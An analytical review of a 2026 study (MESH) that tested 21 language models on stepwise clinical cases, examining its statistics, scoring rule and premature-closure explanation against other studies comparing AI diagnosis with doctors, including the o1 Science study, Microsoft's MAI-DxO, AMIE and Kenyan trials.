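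Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same developer. GPT-5, GPT-4.5 and the GPT-o1 models beat GPT-4o, Grok 4 beat Grok 3, and the two Gemini 3.0 models beat the 1.5 and 2.0 versions. Differences between developers were not significant, though HealthDay reports that GPT models scored highest overall, and Succi also said Grok and ChatGPT tended to do best. Rao and colleagues warn against choosing a model on this basis. A developer's average depends heavily on which versions the study included. xAI had two models, while three of Google's six came from the older 1.5 and 2.0 generations.

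The reasoning models averaged 0.76 and the others 0.67. The 0.67 is inconsistent with its 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 0.70, which should be centered on the mean. A mean of about 0.685 would fit the interval and reduce the gap from 9 points to about 7, the same as in the paper's regression.

The statistical test also treats the three runs of each model as separate observations, giving 33 scores in one group and 30 in the other. Runs of the same model are nearly identical, so the comparison is effectively between 11 models and 10. The gap is large enough that it would probably still be significant if each model were counted once, but the published P value (about 2 in a trillion) overstates the evidence for it.

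Rao and colleagues report a 0.99 probability that a randomly chosen score from a reasoning model is higher than a randomly chosen score from a nonreasoning model. That is hard to reconcile with their placing GPT-4.5, which they class as nonreasoning, among the leaders. Its three runs make up a tenth of the nonreasoning scores. Even if every other nonreasoning run scored below every reasoning run, a probability of 0.99 would require GPT-4.5's runs to score lower in about nine in ten of their comparisons with reasoning runs.

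The reasoning models were mostly newer, and the researchers had switched off optional reasoning settings, so the gap does not show how much reasoning itself helped. The researchers call the gains "modest but significant," but the reasoning models were still weak at differential diagnosis.

### Images, age and sex

Seven of the 18 image-capable models did significantly better on questions with images: GPT-4.5, GPT-o3-Mini, Claude 3 Opus, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and both Gemini 3.0 models. GPT-4.5 had the largest difference, 10 points (95% confidence interval 5 to 14), although the paper also describes it in the same sentence as "nearly a 5-point increase."

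HealthDay describes the models' performance with images as robust and says that most models improved. The press release also says that most improved when given laboratory results and imaging. Only seven of the 18 models improved significantly, so "most" is correct only if it includes differences too small to be significant. Rao and colleagues call the gains "limited and inconsistent" in their discussion.

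The questions with images were different from those without, so the comparison doesn't show that seeing an image helped. In the testicular mass case, for example, the ultrasound comes after the differential diagnosis question, when the model already has more information. Questions with images may also be easier or need fewer correct choices. To measure the value of an image, the researchers could have given the same model the same question with the image and with a written description of it.

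The findings on age seem to conflict. Failure rates were high in cases about young and middle-aged adults, especially for differential diagnosis and management, yet age did not significantly predict accuracy in the regression. This may be because models did worst with patients in the middle of the age range. If age had a single coefficient, the regression tested for a steady rise or fall in accuracy from childhood to old age. It could miss a dip in the middle, because the fall in accuracy before it and the rise after it would partly cancel out.

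The two analyses also use different measures, so an age group whose questions have more correct options could have a higher failure rate at the same accuracy. 2 Minute Medicine lists poor performance in managing young adult patients as one of its two main points, but the age groups have too few cases to justify that emphasis. The patient's sex made no consistent difference in either analysis.

### Whether the models settle on one answer too early

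Rao and colleagues attribute the low differential scores to language models' tendency to "collapse prematurely onto single answers," whereas doctors keep several possibilities open and refine them. They see this as a limitation that persists across generations of models and worry that benchmarks that reward only the final answer encourage it.

If the explanation is right, omissions should greatly outnumber wrong additions, and the failures should be worst on the questions with the most correct options. The main text of the paper does not count the two kinds of error separately, and the published scores cannot replace such a count. Suppose a question has eight options, four of them correct, and each option counts equally:

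| Error | What the model includes | Options judged correctly | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| List too short | 2 correct conditions | 6 of 8 | No |
| List too long | 4 correct and 2 incorrect conditions | 6 of 8 | No |
| One condition swapped for another | 3 correct conditions and 1 incorrect | 6 of 8 | No |

All three models fail the question with an accuracy of 75%, close to the actual average for differential diagnosis. Only the first model fits the study's explanation. If four of the eight options were correct, a model that selected just one of them would judge five options correctly, or 63%, which is below the reported average. If only three were correct, it would score 75%.

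The study also has no direct evidence on whether models refine their lists, because the Manual's format seems to include only one differential diagnosis question per case, before the test results. Researchers would need to ask for the differential again after each new result to see whether a model narrows its list sensibly or keeps a condition that the tests have ruled out. The models usually reached the right diagnosis in the end, either because they revised their early answers well or because their first guess was right.

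Attia takes the second view and suggests that the models may have scored high on final diagnosis because they tend to settle on one answer. This is reasonable for textbook cases, but it is harder to test with these data because low scores would also have fitted the explanation, as a sign that the models had settled on the wrong disease. Atypical cases would be a better test, because a model that settles early should keep the obvious diagnosis even when later findings contradict it.

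Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Performance evaluation of large language models* compared five models with physicians on real emergency cases, and all five gave more comprehensive differential diagnoses than the physicians. The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3, which were also in the MESH study. This result is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to give one answer, although the two raters agreed only moderately on how comprehensive each list was. A model that writes long lists could do well in that study and still fail the MESH questions by including too many diagnoses.

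The MESH marking rule does not seem to fully explain the models' weakness in differential diagnosis. *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* tested models on stepwise kidney disease cases and had specialists rate the answers. All the models were good at summarizing information and interpreting tests, but weak at forming nuanced differentials and planning treatment. When a patient with nephrotic syndrome (a kidney disorder in which the body loses protein in the urine) suddenly developed nocardiosis, a bacterial infection, the models did not adequately change their treatment plans. This failure is closer to the one Rao and colleagues describe, but it concerns treatment, one of the stronger areas in the MESH study.

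Other explanations fit the MESH scores, including strict marking, debatable answer keys and cautious models that keep too many conditions on their lists. These could all be true at once, and some of the remaining errors could come from models settling on a diagnosis too early.

Succi told Healthcare Innovation that he had expected the models to do better. He now believes the weakness is inherent in their architecture, because they predict patterns and need as much information as possible to do so. Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer of the Mount Sinai health system in New York, who was not involved in the study, made a similar argument in the Philadelphia Inquirer. He said chatbots mostly match patterns, which works poorly when information is scarce, while people can reason beyond the data they have.

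Low scores on one set of questions cannot establish a permanent limit. The MESH researchers did not test the same question with different amounts of information, so they could not measure how much having little information affects accuracy. There is also slight evidence that the weakness can shrink. Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the newest models in the study, was 5 points less accurate on differential diagnosis than on diagnostic testing (95% confidence interval 3 to 7), compared with 8 points for the models as a group. One model is not enough to show a trend, but its smaller gap makes a fixed limit harder to defend. Succi acknowledged in the same interview that the technology "may get there in five to 20 years."

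### What the authors concluded, and how others responded

Rao and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models are not ready to make clinical decisions with patients unless a clinician supervises them. They say, as quoted by epocrates, that off-the-shelf models "have not yet achieved the intelligence required for safe deployment." They consider "targeted, clinician-supervised use in low-uncertainty tasks" the most responsible approach today.

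The researchers direct the warning at vendors, citing OpenAI's announcements of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Health and Anthropic's announcement of health care features for Claude. They tested GPT-5, but OpenAI and Anthropic announced the health offerings in January 2026, after the researchers had finished their analyses, so the results apply to those offerings only indirectly.

Succi would be comfortable using the models for visit notes, summaries, billing and plain-language explanations. He is much more wary of using them to answer patients' messages, order laboratory tests or renew prescriptions. This division is based on how much harm a mistake could do and is sensible, but the study supports only part of it. None of the question types involved writing notes or preparing bills, so the study did not test how well the models do the tasks he recommends.

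He also argues that a correct final diagnosis does not excuse a wrong differential, because by then "you may have done 20 extra tests," he told Hall, and delayed the patient's care. That could well happen in a hospital, but it could not happen in the study because every model received the same test results whatever it had answered. The researchers also did not report how many unnecessary tests the models chose or what those tests would have cost.

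The scores on final diagnosis may be a better argument for supervision than those on differential diagnosis. Even the best models failed about one in eleven final diagnosis questions, even though these were textbook cases, someone else had chosen the tests, and the models might have seen the answers in training. An incorrect final diagnosis is also much harder to defend than an incomplete list of possibilities, which can be incomplete for debatable reasons. The case for supervision therefore doesn't depend on the premature-collapse explanation, or on how models compare with doctors, which the study was not designed to measure.

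Many people already use chatbots without supervision. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites a West Health-Gallup Center survey of about 5,600 American adults, one in four of whom had used chatbots for health information. An estimated 14 million people had skipped a visit to a health care provider because of something an AI told them.

The newspaper also asked the five developers about the findings. Anthropic replied that its usage policy treats diagnosis and patient care as high-risk uses and requires a qualified professional to review the output. Rao and colleagues recommend something close to this, but someone who types in symptoms at home usually has no professional to review the answer. OpenAI and Google declined to comment, and DeepSeek and xAI did not respond. According to the same article, OpenAI has been working with more than 250 physicians to make its latest model better at recognizing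 uncertainty and more likely to ask follow-up questions, both of which a doctor needs to do at the start of a case.

HealthDay lists an editorial alongside the paper. In an assessment for Science Media Centre Spain, Susana Manso García called the study robust and well designed, and said it challenges the idea of using language models as autonomous diagnostic tools. She added that testing the models without databases or other tools may underestimate how they would perform in a real clinic, and that few researchers have yet validated the PrIME-LLM score.

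Manso García also reads the results as evidence that good performance on closed-ended questions does not necessarily carry over to clinical reasoning. But the MESH questions had fixed answer keys too, so the contrast is less clear than she suggests: the models did badly on one kind of closed-ended question and well on another.

Nadkarni wants independent organizations to test medical chatbots, and a public debate about whether a federal agency or a trade group should oversee them. Attia compares the models to new drugs, which regulators do not approve just because early tests are promising. He accepts supervised use for summaries and documentation, but for diagnosis he wants studies that follow real patients and show better outcomes. A higher score on the MESH cases, even on the differential diagnosis, would not meet that standard.

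## Tests built differently, and comparisons with doctors

No doctors answered the 29 cases, so nobody knows how a doctor would have scored. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their study "was not designed to answer human comparison questions" and that the PrIME-LLM score is not meant to show whether models are equal or inferior to clinicians. Yet they explain the models' weak differential diagnoses by contrasting models with clinicians, even though they have data only on the models.

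### What a doctor's score would add

A failure rate above 80% could mean that models are bad at differential diagnosis, or that almost anyone would fail under all-or-nothing marking. Doctors' answers to the same questions would help show which is true. If doctors failed 75% of the differential questions, the marking and the answer key would probably account for most of the models' failures, but a 30% failure rate among doctors would mean the models had a serious weakness that strict marking could not explain.

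Doctors' scores would also show whether only models do worse on the differential than on the final diagnosis. If doctors scored 20 points lower on the differential too, the questions would be the most likely cause.

For a fair comparison, the doctors would need the same lists of options as the models, and the markers should not know who wrote each answer. The researchers would also have to decide whether to recruit generalists or specialists and whether to let them look things up. With 29 differential questions, the test could detect only a large gap between doctors and models. If a model failed 24 of them and a doctor failed 17, the difference of 24 percentage points would be close to what chance could produce.

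### OpenAI's o1 on published cases

Seventeen days after the MESH paper appeared, *Science* published a study with much more favorable results. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) ran six experiments on OpenAI's o1 series and compared it with doctors. They concluded that language models have "eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning." Some experiments used o1, which was also one of the 21 MESH models, and others used an earlier version, o1-preview.

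One experiment used 143 diagnostic cases published between 2021 and September 2024 in the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s clinicopathological conferences, a long-running series of difficult cases with known answers. For each case, o1-preview listed possible diagnoses. Two doctors then scored the list on the Bond scale, where 0 means nothing on the list is close to the right diagnosis and 5 means the list contains the exact diagnosis.

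o1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its list in 78.3% of cases (95% confidence interval 70.7% to 84.8%) and ranked it first in 52%. The researchers also report 97.9%, but this counts lists whose best suggestion was only very close or potentially helpful.

The model may have seen some of these cases in training. Its accuracy was 79.8% on cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 34 later cases, too few to rule out a modest benefit from memorization. Still, 73.5% is a high score on cases the model was unlikely to have seen, and the MESH study has no equivalent check.

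### Containing the answer and matching the key

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the *Science* paper, includes a case that shows how much the Bond scale differs from the MESH rule. The patient was infected with *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, a bacterium that people usually catch from animals. o1-preview gave anthrax as the most likely diagnosis and put the correct infection third in a list of seven. The list scored 5 on the Bond scale, the maximum. Under the MESH rule, it would have earned full credit only if the answer key had accepted all seven conditions and no others.

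A fully correct MESH answer would also score 5 on the Bond scale, provided the answer key includes the patient's actual disease. But a list that scores 5 for containing the disease can still fall short on MESH by leaving out a plausible alternative or adding an implausible one.

The MESH results are therefore a poor measure of how often a model's list contained the right disease. Suppose a question has six options, one of which is the patient's actual disease. If a model includes that disease 95% of the time and judges each of the other five options correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors, its accuracy is 74% and its failure rate is 84%. A second model that includes the disease only 67% of the time but judges each of the others correctly 76% of the time also has an accuracy of about 74%, and its failure rate is 83%. Both models would fit the MESH figures for differential diagnosis,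 though the first misses the patient's disease in one case out of 20 and the second in one out of three.

The Bond scale has the opposite weakness. It is a good measure of whether a model listed the right disease, but longer lists are more likely to include that disease and lose no points for poor suggestions.

Another of the *Science* experiments, the task most like the MESH differential question, came closer to measuring whether a list of diagnoses was complete. It used 18 teaching cases for which doctors had previously agreed on the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions doctors should consider from the start. Given only the information available at triage (the first assessment of how urgently a patient needs care), o1-preview included a median of 92% of these diagnoses. This was not significantly better than GPT-4, senior doctors or doctors in training, though with so few cases,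 a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

On a 10-point scale for written clinical reasoning, o1-preview received a perfect score for 78 of 80 answers, while senior doctors received one for 28 of 80. However, a model can explain its reasoning thoroughly and still omit a dangerous condition.

### o1 and doctors in the emergency department

The *Science* team also used the records of 76 real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. o1, GPT-4o and two senior internal medicine doctors each read the records from three points in the visit and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess, one answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

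These are the shares of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one:

| Point in the visit | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Evaluation by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1's lead was largest at triage, where it had the least information. It found the diagnosis in 9 more patients than the first doctor and 13 more than the second. By admission, its lead over the first doctor was down to two patients. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences at the first two points but not at the third.

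With less information, o1 became less accurate, but the doctors' accuracy fell further. o1's accuracy was 14.5 points lower at triage than at admission, compared with 23.6 points lower for the first doctor and 19.7 for the second. This fits poorly with Rao and Succi's view that scarce information is a particular problem for language models.

None of the three points matches the MESH differential question exactly. According to the preprint, the triage record held the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, along with the nurse's note and presumptive diagnosis. That is much less than the full history and examination in the MESH cases. The second record held the history and examination, but also scans, laboratory results and the emergency physician's reasoning, which a model or doctor could use in answering.

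The comparison was narrower than some of the publicity suggested. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praised the paper in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* but called the first sentence of its press release too optimistic for claiming that the model beat doctors in emergency room decisions. The task was to write a second opinion from records. The researchers call the comparison a proof of concept, since emergency doctors spend much of their effort deciding who needs immediate treatment and who can go home. Only two doctors took part, neither of them an emergency specialist, and they could not see or question the patients. All the patients were ill enough for the hospital to admit them, so the results may not apply to those it sent home.

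### When the model must ask for the facts

In the MESH cases, a model receives the next test result regardless of its earlier answers. By contrast, the benchmark in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) turns 304 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases into exercises in which the model or doctor has to find the facts.

Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The model can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. If someone orders a test that the original case did not include, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result. An earlier version replied "not available," which revealed that the request was off track. Doctors who reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's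 replies flagged eight as potentially problematic and found none that revealed the diagnosis.

A third language model compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, which means any remaining error would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged. The researchers also add up the costs, counting $300 for each visit plus the price of every test, based on one large US health system's price list.

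| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, for maximum accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors, who keep a ranked list of diagnoses, choose tests, look for contrary evidence, watch costs and check the work. Nori and colleagues describe a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the five roles, o3 focused on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and reached the wrong diagnosis. MAI-DxO asked the patient about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and solved the case for $795.

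The doctors worked under unusual conditions. They had a median of 12 years of experience, but all were generalists, and in practice they might have referred many of these patients to specialists. The researchers barred them from using search engines, language models and other online sources, because the cases and their answers are published online. The researchers also asked the doctors to complete as many cases as possible during the study period, which may have encouraged them to hurry. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

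The doctors worked on rare and difficult cases without books, colleagues or the internet, so the gap of nearly 60 points between them and o3 does not measure how much better o3 would be than a doctor at work. The doctors attempted only the 56 most recent cases, but this does not explain the gap, since the AI systems tended to do better on those than on the full set.

*Science* published a later version of the Microsoft research on 22 October 2026. In that version, the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The 2025 preprint reported four times the doctors' accuracy. The published study used two sets of cases, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026),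 so the two ratios are not directly comparable. Both versions relied on simulated consultations.

The benchmark provides some evidence for Succi's argument that a poor early list leads to poor testing. Nori and colleagues report that weaker models considered fewer diagnoses and so never ordered the tests needed to check for the right one. They also observed that o3 without the five roles seemed to anchor on its first impressions, which resembles the claim in the MESH study that models settle too early. They based this observation on a selection of cases in which o3 and MAI-DxO disagreed, so it does not show how common the problem is.

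### Doctors and models on the same Kenyan cases

We can learn little about everyday care from the hard cases in American journals. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau et al., 2026) used 507 cases that Kenyan nurses had written about the problems they meet in local clinics. Five models and 51 Kenyan doctors wrote free-text answers to the cases. Six experienced family doctors, working in pairs, rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without being told who had written them.

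The doctors' average rating was lower than that of every model on 9 of the 11 qualities. These are four of them:

| Quality | Doctors | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Accuracy and expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| Leaving out little critical information | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Including little unnecessary information | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

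The largest gap in the table is on omissions, but the doctors wrote much shorter answers, with a median of 100 words, by hand. The models' medians ranged from 377 words for DeepSeek-R1 to 1,015 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A longer answer has more room for alternative diagnoses, treatment steps and warnings. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that the models' longer answers did not seem to contain more irrelevant material.

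Length probably does not explain the whole gap. The five models had similar ratings although some wrote almost three times as much as others, so words beyond the first few hundred seem to have made little difference. But this does not show how a model would do with 100 words. The researchers could find out by limiting the models to the doctors' length.

The two groups also had different instructions. The doctors were to advise a nurse, whose basic competence they could assume, and to give up to three possible diagnoses where appropriate. The models were prompted to act as a professor of primary healthcare and to draw on local guidelines. Mwaniki's team says that the two tasks were not meant to be equivalent and that a doctor's short answer may have been sensible for a busy clinic.

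More than half of the doctors had less than a year of experience. Such doctors staff many Kenyan clinics, but the study is therefore a comparison with junior doctors. However, the researchers had discarded 231 incomplete or poor answers from doctors before drawing the sample, which would have raised the doctors' average. The raters often disagreed, and the length and style of an answer may have revealed its source.

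### Later tests with staged information

Two tests from 2026 examined what models do between first symptoms and final diagnosis. In *VeriDx* (2026), models receive information gradually and have to update their differential, request examinations and revise their decisions. The researchers found that leading models did well when given all the facts at once but substantially worse when given them in stages, even though each stage contained enough information for a sound judgment. Many still reached an acceptable final diagnosis after poor intermediate reasoning.

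That is close to the MESH pattern, but these models often made their lists too long and failed to narrow them when new evidence arrived. The MESH study describes the opposite error, narrowing too early.

*DDX-TRACE* (2026) tests models that can interpret images and have to request the evidence they want. The leading models' diagnoses improved as they gathered more evidence, but a better diagnosis did not always mean that the model had done all the essential examinations. Some models stopped early, while others kept requesting examinations without improving, including MedGemma 27B, a Google medical model that was among those requesting the most. A score for the final diagnosis alone would not show these problems.

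### Studies with patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred patients described their problem to AMIE in a text chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE chose its own questions and then suggested possible diagnoses. Eight weeks later, the researchers took the final diagnosis from each patient's medical record. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its first three suggestions in 75%.

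Evaluators who did not know the source rated AMIE's differential diagnoses about as highly as those of the clinic's doctors and other primary care providers. The providers' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective. The comparison of differentials is hard to interpret, because the providers received AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses before the appointment and could have borrowed from them. Unlike AMIE, they could also examine the patient.

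A supervising physician watched every chat and never had to stop one on safety grounds. However, the supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the published version of the study, with 98 patients. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The study had no comparison group of patients who went without AMIE, so it cannot show whether AMIE improved care.

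A much larger trial in Kenya did have such a group. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, treated the patients. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with a language model built into the medical record and 51 to work without it. The model gave advice automatically as the officer wrote notes, and the officer decided whether to follow it.

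Expert reviewers examined the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with the model had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 in favor of the AI group, though the 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, which would mean no effect.

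Treatment failure was rarer than the researchers had expected, so the trial could have missed a small benefit. In 1,000 visits that triggered the system's most serious warnings, officers also followed the advice fully in only about 20% and partly in 57%, though reviewers considered it definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92%. Supervised use, which Rao and colleagues recommend, therefore depends on whether clinicians follow good advice as well as whether they catch bad advice.

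### Which disagreements come from design

| Study | Who chooses the information | What counts as correct | Doctors or other clinicians | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Case author, in a fixed order | All the correct options and no others | None | Every model failed more than 80% of differential questions |
| Brodeur and colleagues, published cases | Case author, all at once | Exact diagnosis anywhere in the list | Earlier results on some of the cases | o1-preview 78% |
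| Brodeur and colleagues, emergency cases | Hospital staff | Exact or very close diagnosis in a list of up to five | Two | At triage, o1 67%, doctors 55% and 50% |
| Nori and colleagues | The model or doctor | One final diagnosis, close enough to leave treatment largely unchanged | 21, without outside sources | o3 79%, doctors 20% |
| Mwaniki and colleagues | Nurse who wrote the case | Ratings on 11 qualities | 51, mostly junior | Models higher on 9 of 11 |
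| Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues | AMIE, by questioning the patient | Final diagnosis in the list | The clinic's own, who could see AMIE's list | AMIE 90%, with differentials of similar quality |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Clinical officer | No treatment failure within 14 days | 103 clinical officers, about half with AI | No significant difference |

The results differ most sharply on whether models are good at differential diagnosis, largely because the studies marked answers differently. The MESH study and the emergency department study both tested o1 and GPT-4o. o1 failed more than 80% of the MESH differential questions, yet its lists in the emergency department study contained the right diagnosis more often than the doctors' did. Both results can be correct, because a list can include the patient's disease without matching an answer key. Rescoring the MESH transcripts for whether each list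 contained the final diagnosis would show how much of the disagreement remains.

The size of the models' lead over doctors also depends on the test's design. Doctors were right 20% of the time on Microsoft's cases and 50% to 79% of the time in the Boston emergency department. Microsoft's cases were rarer and harder, and the doctors working on them had to find the facts themselves and give a single answer instead of a list of five. A doctor baseline for the MESH cases would require testing doctors on those same cases.

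The disagreement over how models go wrong may be real. Nori's team saw signs in o3 of the early narrowing that the MESH team suspects, but *VeriDx* found lists that were too long. Different models may err in different directions, or the same model may make both errors, depending on whether the prompt calls for a diagnosis or a list. The *VeriDx* finding comes from examining the models' intermediate reasoning directly, whereas the MESH team inferred early narrowing from the models' scores.

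Results also differ on how well models choose tests. Choosing tests was the models' second-weakest area in the MESH study and their weakest in Chai and Zomorrodi's. In the *Science* study, o1-preview chose the correct test in 87.5% of 136 published cases. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, since the *Science* scale had no explicit deduction for unnecessary tests. In one of the preprint's examples, a plan with more than 20 tests for suspected Crohn's disease counted as helpful.

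Microsoft's cost figures suggest that at least some models order too many tests. o3 spent more than two and a half times as much per case as the doctors, although it solved far more cases. MAI-DxO, using the same model, reached similar accuracy for less than a third of o3's cost. GPT-4o spent slightly less than the doctors. Succi's concern about 20 extra tests may apply to some models much more than to others, and the way a system prompts its model can greatly reduce the waste.
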